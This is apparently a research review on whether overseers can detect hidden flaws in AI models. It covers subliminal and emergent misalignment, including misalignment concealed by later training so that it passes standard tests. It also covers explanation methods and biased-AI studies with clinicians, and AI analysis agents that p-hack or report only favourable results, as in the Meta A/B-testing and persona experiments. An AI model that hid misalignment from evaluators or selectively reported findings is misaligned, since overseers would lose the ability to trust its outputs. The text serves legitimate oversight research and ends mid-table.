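Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. They told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and used 10,000 of the rest to train a "student", a copy of the same model that had not seen the instruction about wolves. They asked the student 50 questions about things like its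 favourite animal, 100 times each. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in as many as 50.4% afterwards.

The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, a short standing instruction that comes before a user's message. The student model was Qwen, whose usual prompt gives its name. The researchers also tried an empty prompt and one that called it ChatGPT. The table gives the highest observed share of answers mentioning wolves for each combination.

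| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

In each column, the highest figure comes from the student whose training used the same prompt as the test. An overseer who tested the first student with the ChatGPT prompt would find almost the same share of wolves as for the student trained with no prompt, and could easily conclude that nothing had happened.

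Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The preference for cats passed on best with fairly few added weights and the preference for eagles with more, while a preference for dolphins never passed on. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

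LoRA may not be the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the service as training all the weights. If that is correct and also applies to Cloud and colleagues' earlier experiments, the effect can occur without LoRA.

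The preference must be in the data in some form, since the student learned only from the numbers. Nief and colleagues cite work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who traced it to the points where the teacher and the student would have continued a list differently. Leaving those points out of the training removes the effect, but finding them requires access to the models. A person who has only the lists might notice that some numbers appear slightly too often, but would have no reason to connect them with wolves.

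### Narrow training with broad effects

In a second group of experiments, people can easily see the faults in the training data but not their effects on the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

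A security expert could have found the flaws in the code, but would probably have predicted only that the model would write more insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same kind of result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

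Models trained on subtly wrong answers, which an inspector is more likely to miss, showed slightly more misalignment than models trained on obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring excluded absurd replies as incoherent, and the models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

Even training examples that look good may cause some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones, which an inspector would presumably have approved, also caused some. Wang and colleagues had found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

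By 2026 other researchers had reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but it does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, two very large ones showed it in both of their training runs, and three others showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that all four large models it tested became less aligned after training on insecure code. The misalignment tends to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

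Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment with an even simpler method, training afterwards on only about 200 harmless examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such training can hide the problem. After as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, models trained on insecure code could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled that code, for instance by asking for the answer in a programming format.

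In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish or seafood and harmless otherwise. When poisonous recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers to the three questions they singled out were misaligned. A careful reader could spot a poisonous recipe without any statistics, and might remove the ones she found. A table of poison against ingredients would also have shown her a ΔP of 1 for fish or seafood, which is a good reason to test the finished model on questions about the sea.

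## Whether people can find the cue a model relies on

An overseer who can't inspect the training data has to look for shortcuts in the finished model. For a while, explanation methods seemed to make this easy. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin applied a method called LIME to a model that identified wolves. LIME estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the explanations showed that the model relied on the snow in the background.

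Snow is an unusually easy cue to spot, because it fills much of the picture and anyone can tell that it isn't part of a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that in many cases where explanation methods succeeded, the researchers already knew or suspected which cue the model was using. Ordinary users tended to struggle. To find out why the results differed, the team built models that relied on known cues and tested explanation methods on them, first by calculation and then with people.

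### Heat maps and a planted tag

The team planted a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class only. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked children who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to look for the cue and ignore the bones.

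Finding such a cue depends on the user's choices, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag would make the right ones only by luck. A heat map highlights the pixels that most affected the output for one image, so an engineer will catch the tag only if she picks an X-ray that has one and asks what pushed the model towards "pre-puberty". With TCAV, the user collects pictures that share a feature, and the method measures how sensitive a diagnosis is to that feature, so she has to think of the tag herself. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's answer on a new image. They reveal the tag only if the new image has one and she notices that the top-ranked images have it too.

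Even the right choices can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues took images with a tag and compared each model's heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Some of the models relied on the tag and others ignored it. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Heat-map method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
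|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the heat maps scored almost the same whether or not the model used the tag, so an overseer who saw a bright tag would have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. Heat maps from hand X-ray models that relied on the blurred background scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so an overseer would probably have missed that cue.

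TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they left the cue off the list of concepts, the scores of faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart.

Influence functions could even make a faulty model look sound. One check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the new image, as they should if the model has learned the right features. Faulty models did better on this check than sound ones, presumably because every tagged image in the training set came from one class.

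### What 200 reviewers recommended

The 200 participants in the dog-breed study rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one type of explanation. These are the median ratings with and without the warning about possible spurious signals.

| | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
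|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were warned and saw concept scores were the only group whose median rating of the faulty model fell below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led unwarned participants to conclusively reject a faulty model.

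The medians are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a one-point difference may not mean much, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model a point higher than the sound one, without any obvious justification. A rating of 3 is also not much use in practice, since it is neither an approval nor a rejection.

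Judging by the table, the warning may also have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. With concept scores, the sound model's median fell from 4 to 3 and the faulty model's from 3 to 2, so the gap stayed at one point. With heat maps, neither median changed. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but a reviewer who lowers every rating by a point will reject more sound models as well as more faulty ones.

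Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 had "major familiarity" with the field, and 99 had little or none. The models were ordinary image classifiers of the period, so the results may not carry over to the systems that overseers review in 2026.

The results depend so much on the cue, the method and the user's suspicions that "do explanations help?" is too broad a question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already argued that researchers should treat explanation methods like a doctor's instruments and test each one for a narrow purpose. An X-ray, for example, can find a fracture but can't show whether a patient is healthy.

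Their example is a model that reports a tennis racket because there is a person in the picture. They would test separately for a model that treats one object as a sign that another is absent. This reliance is harder to detect because the two objects seldom appear together, so a user has few pictures to examine. Automatic techniques can have the same limitation as people. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on shortcuts in medical imaging, notes that methods for detecting bias often look for a single type of bias that someone must already know about.

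### Information that a classifier can read

An explanation may also contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the human user with a second machine-learning model, which had to predict from an explanation whether the explained model relied on a planted cue.

They used simple computer-generated images, such as hearts and ovals. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type, labeled with the right answers, and then used the explanations of the other 60 models to judge whether each relied on the cue. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one of the two sets of images,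 the classifier's accuracy was as follows.

| | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Extracted concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

The influential training images were the most informative for every cue. When the new image lacked the square and came from a class that the square had never marked, the classifier was still right 86% of the time with them, compared with 59% with heat maps. An overseer who doesn't know the cue will often be looking at an image like that. However, in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw influential training images gave faulty and sound models the same median rating.

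This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. Comparing the classifier with Adebayo's participants doesn't establish Cardozo and colleagues' further claim that people often can't perceive that information. The classifier was trained on 140 models with known answers, while an overseer usually has one model and no answers. People might also improve with practice. The images were much simpler than X-rays or photographs of dogs.

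Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo's team had used. They constructed ideal heat maps, which revealed the shortcut wherever possible, and others that were pure noise. The ideal maps and the noise scored almost the same on the measure meant for unknown cues (0.991 and 0.996), but the trained classifier scored 82% with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise. The similar figures for dog photographs in the earlier table may therefore partly reflect an insensitive measure. This criticism does not affect the 200 participants' ratings.

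### Clinicians with a biased model

Most people who encounter a model's shortcut in practice are using the model, not auditing it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied such users in a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers gave clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

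Each clinician first judged two cases alone, and their average accuracy was 73%. They then judged six cases with AI ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of what the AI had used. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

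| | AI rating only | AI rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Since each case required three judgments, a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong judgment for every three patients. The heat maps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is also possible. According to The Hospitalist, which interviewed Jabbour, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted a diagnosis the patient didn't have.

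The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. For the model that relied on age, the heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density suggests that a patient is older. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the model's ratings.

Some clinicians may have gone wrong because they ignored the heat map. Others may have seen the highlighted collarbones without realising what they implied, since a heat map shows where a model's evidence came from but not what the evidence was. Both groups would have missed the cue. But some clinicians may have understood that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and still let its high rating for pneumonia influence their diagnosis. A clearer heat map wouldn't prevent that error, because they would have recognised the cue but failed to discount it.

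Diagnostic accuracy, the trial's main outcome, doesn't show whether clinicians missed the cue or saw it but failed to discount it. A researcher could find out by asking them after each case what the AI had relied on. Those who named the bones but still diagnosed pneumonia wrongly would have seen the cue and failed to discount it. They wouldn't need to work out that the model was using age, because noticing that it had ignored the lungs would be reason enough to distrust it. Working out the age rule would be much harder, because each clinician saw only three cases with biased ratings.

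Heat maps may add little even when a model is sound. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Noticing mistakes and repeating them

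A simpler experiment can test whether people discount bad advice, because every participant can see the evidence against it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used the tissue pictures from Blanco and colleagues' study of ambiguous cases. Participants had to say whether each sample contained more dark or more light cells, because the majority color determined whether the patient had an invented disease. A label above each picture gave advice that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had scripted. The advice was wrong on every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right on all the others.

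Those samples weren't difficult, as people working alone misjudged about 6% of them. In a first experiment with 169 students, those who had the AI's advice misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two online experiments, each with about 200 people, also tested the effect of switching the AI off or on. The table shows the share of the 40/60 samples that each group misjudged.

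| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

The last row is perhaps the most discouraging. These people had just classified 40 samples well on their own, but they began making mistakes as soon as the AI appeared. Vicente and Matute had expected the practice to protect them.

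Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had worked with it said they had detected errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third. So part of the problem was that people failed to discount advice from a source they knew was unreliable. But it is easier to notice that an adviser is sometimes wrong than to notice when. The AI's errors depended entirely on the type of sample (a ΔP of 1), and the figures don't show how many participants found this rule.

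People also kept making the error after the AI was gone, as the first and third rows show. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to start paying attention again, or may have learned a new standard for classifying samples. In the third experiment, five samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no right answer. People who had started with the AI classified 3.7 of these on average in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. This favours the second explanation, since people who were merely inattentive should have guessed either way about equally often.

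*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened in several domains and with a widely used image generator. People may therefore absorb a model's cue without being able to name it, and an overseer who works with a model every day could come to share the bias she is supposed to find.

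### Whether a warning helps

A reminder might help people who know that an AI makes mistakes but don't act on that knowledge. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the tissue task with 175 students. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The true error rate was 10 in 60, or 17%.

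| What participants read | Errors on 40/60 samples with AI | Errors on 40/60 samples after AI was removed | Their estimate of AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |

The "20% wrong" group did better than the group with no figure, and the difference was significant in the second half of the phase with the AI. In that half, it did not do significantly better than the "80% correct" group, so the experiment only weakly supports emphasising errors over successes. The groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed.

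The group with no figure followed bad advice most often, although it had the most accurate idea of how often the AI was wrong. An overall error rate averages over all the samples, so it doesn't show that the mistakes are concentrated in one type. Those participants could have told an auditor roughly how reliable the AI was, but they would still have missed its bias on nearly balanced samples.

The figures did not make people reject good advice. All three groups made about the same small number of mistakes on the samples where the AI was right. In the dog-breed study, by contrast, people who had the warning and saw concept scores gave the sound model lower ratings too. The difference is probably because anyone could check the AI's advice here by looking at the cells, whereas Adebayo's participants had no independent way to find out what the classifier relied on.

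In two further experiments by Vicente and Matute, a general warning that AI systems can be wrong and biased also reduced the carry-over of bias. Warned participants who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI.

### Learning from a hundred examples

Training on examples with known answers made Cardozo and colleagues' classifier good at spotting faulty models. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried something similar with people, using text instead of images. They gave harmful requests to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply. They then asked people to read each request and the model's reasoning and predict whether the reply would be safe or unsafe, counting a refusal as safe.

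The reasoning often contained signs of both refusal and compliance. In one example, it included statements that the request was illegal and that the model should not respond, but the model then gave the harmful instructions. A reader who expects a refusal whenever the word "illegal" appears will get such cases wrong.

Seven computer science graduate students, all used to working with language models, made predictions for 60 items. One group had 100 examples with their outcomes, and the other had only instructions.

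| | With 100 examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Agreement within the group (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines two measures: the share of the replies a person called safe that were safe, and the share of the safe replies that the person found. If 15 of the 60 replies were safe, and someone called 15 replies safe but was right about only eight, their F1 score would be 0.53 and their accuracy 77%, close to what the students achieved. Someone could get 75% accuracy by calling every reply unsafe without reading any, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here.

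In interviews afterwards, the students said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or words like "illegal", although they noted that these were not consistently connected with the outcome. Chan and colleagues suggest that the students had overfitted to surface features, as a model does when it learns a shortcut.

Even in a hundred examples, a reader can find a pattern that arose by chance. Suppose a quarter of the replies are safe, and a reader considers a feature that appears in half of the examples and has no bearing on safety. There is about a 5% chance that the share of safe replies with and without the feature will differ by more than 17 percentage points. If the reader considers 20 independent features like this, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a gap that large. Different readers may settle on different features, which could explain why the group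 with examples agreed less, though the study was much too small to establish this.

With only seven people split between two groups, the difference between 0.52 and 0.57 isn't meaningful, so the study can't show that examples make people worse. It's also unclear how thoroughly the students used the examples. One spent over an hour on them and found no reliable strategy, while another found them intuitive enough not to consult again. One estimated that studying the whole set properly would take at least 12 hours. The result is better evidence that people won't learn much from a set of long transcripts than that they couldn't learn from a well-designed course.

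Chan and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the same 100 examples, and it outscored the students. The probe used the model's internal activity during reasoning, which the students never saw, so the comparison doesn't show that the students read the text badly. Programs that had only the text also did poorly. On a larger set of replies to one collection of harmful requests, the language model GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.52 and classifiers built to recognise harmful content scored about the same, compared with 0.69 for the probe.

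The text may not have contained enough information to predict the reply, in which case more practice would not have helped the students much. The study used small open models from early 2025 that had been trained further on mathematics and science problems, without additional safety training. Other models' written reasoning may be a better or worse guide to what they do.

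## Whether reviewers can check statistical findings reported by AI

An AI agent can calculate ΔP, or a far more complicated statistic, from a dataset without the errors people make when they read cases one at a time. A reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the relationship it reports, and the answer depends partly on how many other relationships the agent examined first.

Agents run the same risk of finding chance patterns as someone reading through a hundred transcripts. An agent that runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, when none of the relationships is real, also has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false positive, a significant result with no real relationship behind it. Half the time, the smallest of the 20 p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no relationship) will be below 0.034. The agent could report that test alone,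 with clean data, working code and a correctly calculated p-value. Its report would be identical to one from an agent that had planned this single test before seeing the data, but a reader can take only the planned test's p-value at face value. A reader who knew about the other 19 tests could correct for them by lowering the threshold to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%, but the report doesn't mention them.

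People who look through dozens of charts for a pattern run the same risk, but agents can search much faster. In the study by Miao and colleagues, each agent took about 15 minutes to fit its 100 models. Fitting 100 models gives many more chances of a false positive than fitting one, though fewer than 100 independent chances, because models fitted to the same data overlap.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

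Miao and colleagues chose four questions that human researchers disagree on and gave the agents opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief about the subject.

| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International survey of social attitudes, about 152,000 people | Against and for immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health and nutrition survey | Against and for coffee |
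| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Survey of about 51,000 US high-school students | Believer and sceptic |
| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | Microbiome project, 5,912 people | Believer and sceptic |

Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none included an instruction to reach a particular result. Twenty agents worked on each question with each persona, which produced 160 reports. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds, and then chose one model to report.

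The personas led to different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or two percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes.

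The groups' estimates were almost identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and further apart when the agents chose which model to report. Many of the choices that affected the estimates looked harmless. For example, the foreign-born share of the population and migration flows are both reasonable measures of immigration, but models that used the share tended strongly towards negative estimates, while models that used flows tended towards positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents.

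### What the reviews could detect

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The human reviewers made 120 judgments on 40 of the analyses, three for each, without knowing the persona or that an AI had done the work. In 31 of the 40 (78%), a majority of the judgments were passes.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing findings came from methodologically sound analyses. The human judgments are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the reviewers agreed with one another little more often than chance. The published agreement score implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict on roughly 60% of the analyses, compared with 57% by chance. On average, reviewers passed 69% of the analyses. If they had passed analyses at random at that rate, a majority would have been favourable about 77% of the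 time, which is almost exactly the actual figure. The panel seldom agreed that an analysis had a serious error, but it also didn't reliably separate sound analyses from flawed ones.

The reviewers may have disagreed because of their own limitations or because the summaries contained so little information. They failed to detect selection because nothing they were given could show why an agent had picked one acceptable method over another, so a better statistician would have done no better with the same material. Their instructions were to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, and not to count a different measure, sample or model as a mistake. Judging by the published examples, the summaries also left out the estimate. Another agent had already checked the statistical inference and repaired it where necessary.

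Background knowledge can give a reviewer some grounds for suspicion. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an analysis's description whether its estimate was positive. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would tell which was which 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, since similar analyses by the same agent could appear in both the training and test data. Still, a reviewer who knew in which direction each measure tended to push the estimate could ask why the agent had chosen it, though the choice might be innocent.

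Reviewers can also compare a reported result with the results of many other acceptable analyses. For about $100, the researchers collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, all of which had passed AI review. The middle 95% of their z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The researchers' m-value is the share of these analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction, doubled to allow for both directions. A small m-value means that few other acceptable analyses give such an extreme result.

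The m-value was below 0.05 for 40% of the significant results that the human teams reported, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. This suggests that the human teams reported selectively, although about a fifth of their analyses used kinds of model that the agents never tried. A result with an ordinary m-value can still be wrong, because most of the 4,392 analyses could share the same confound.

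### Correct numbers from a biased search

The four questions came from an experiment, but the same thing happens at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The language model decides which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculates every figure in the report's tables and charts. This protects against invented numbers but not against selective analysis. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, for instance by removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users requested it themselves. One asked whether any seven-day period was significant, and another wanted a valid reason to drop a date that kept the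 result from being significant.

A four-week test contains 22 different seven-day periods. If the product change has no effect and the weeks are independent, testing just the four separate weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and testing the overlapping periods as well raises it further. This risk remains even though the code can correctly calculate the p-value for the week with the strongest result.

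Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions that someone added after seeing results, and extensions of a running test. Staff may search the data freely when tracking down a fault, but a decision to launch should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began. Because the audit covers the session itself, it can catch searches that a review of the report would miss. Daley and colleagues don't say how often the agent suggested p-hacking or how many cases the audit misses.

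Outside reviewers often lack the records they need to reproduce an AI system's run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 24 AI research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or logs. They counted 67% as disclosing how results were selected. That figure is rough, because a second coder, who read only the abstracts for ten of the systems, agreed with the first on this point for six of them.

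### What human reviewers catch

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check an early AI assistant's analyses. The analysts used the assistant's code and explanations, along with data tables and charts. They often started by working out what the AI had done, and checked whether the data made sense once they had noticed a problem.

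Checking the procedure before the data risks missing errors, as an invented example in the paper illustrates. A company wants to know how many of the products it sold in November were returned. The assistant counts returned units instead of distinct products, so it answers five when the right answer is two. The code runs and the explanation sounds sensible, so an analyst who is satisfied with the procedure may never open the table that would expose the mistake.

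AI reviewers can check code more thoroughly than most people do, but they miss problems that people find. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects. Each agent found about a third of the problems that people had raised.

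All four agents missed 271 of those problems, including 77 about statistical or scientific interpretation. For example, plots from some projects showed that a model fitted the data about equally well at every possible value of a parameter. Human reviewers recognised that the data could not determine the parameter's value, and that the search for the best value had not necessarily failed. They also caught conclusions that contradicted the statistical tests they were based on.

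The agents also found serious bugs that the people had missed. For example, all four agents noticed that one epidemic model calculated the number of people losing their immunity from how many were infected, when it should have used how many had recovered.

An AI system also matched the two sets of comments. When the researchers checked its matches, 75% were clearly right and 7% were wrong, so the counts are approximate. More importantly, students wrote the projects, and AI analyses may go wrong in different ways.

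Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human oversight of research by AI agents. In 100 runs, the agents worked from research question to manuscript without human involvement. In another 100, a person chose the question, approved the method and decided whether to publish. The person made the first two decisions before seeing any estimates, which makes it harder to select a favourable result. The supervised system also used fixed code to prepare data and calculate estimates, while the unsupervised agents wrote their own. Expert raters found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

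Part of that improvement comes from the scoring, since a run counted as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. The raters also judged whether each study's design could support its causal claim, and 65% of supervised runs passed, compared with 31% of unsupervised ones. That means 35 of the 100 supervised runs had inadequate designs, more than twice the number of official failures.

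A smaller experiment separated the human decisions from the fixed code. The table shows how many of 20 runs failed in each condition.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 | 7 |
| Code written by the agent | 9 | 14 |

In total, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 without, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The fixed code made a clearer difference, with 11 failures when it was used and 23 when it was not. Human oversight probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the scoring rule favoured runs in which a person could refuse to publish.

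### Replaying the agent's choice

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment from the forking-paths study. They found a similar split between personas with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no split with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Newer agents still select favourable results if the request encourages it. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". Four recent models reported a significant p-value in 54% to 98% of the trials.

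The agents often corrected for the number of tests they had run, but reviewers can't rely on these corrections. The opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model. The number of tests also varied from run to run, and GPT-6.1-Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194 in repeated runs on samples from one dataset. Even an accurate count leaves out the tests an agent would have run if the data had looked different.

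Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method, selective replay, that measures how much an agent's choice depends on the results. It starts from the finished analysis and its p-value. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the finished analysis on each. They sort the samples into those where its p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. Then they restart the agent on samples of both kinds, with the original prompt and no memory of its earlier work, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again. An agent that ignores the results will choose it equally often in both groups. If the agent prefers favourable results, it will choose the analysis more often where the p-value is low. The correction is

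corrected p = p × (rate of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this low or lower) / (overall rate of choosing it)

In one test, GPT-6-Luna received a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The agent fitted the same model to six welfare questions and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.0123. Its log described the other models as a "breadth check". In the replays, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples with an equally low p-value (15.8%) and in 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If immigration had no effect, a p-value this low would occur 1.23% of the time, so the overall rate of choosing the analysis is

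0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% = 6.5%

The agent was about 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose this analysis when its result looked this good, and the corrected p-value is 0.030. The finding remains significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the agent reported. The analysis's m-value of 0.23 did not reveal this selection, because many other agents' analyses of the same data also produced negative estimates.

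An AI can look at many results without using them to choose its analysis. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 said it had looked at about 30 results, but it was no more likely to choose an analysis when the p-value was low, so multiplying its p-value by 30 would have been far too harsh. On the same data, the correction raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value from 0.025 to 0.043.

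The researchers tested the method on data where they knew the true effects. For the real trials in the table, they had either shuffled the treatment labels among participants or invented a treatment, so the treatment could have no effect. The last column shows how often a test chosen in advance would find a significant result.

| Data | Significant as reported by agent | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
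|---|---|---|---|
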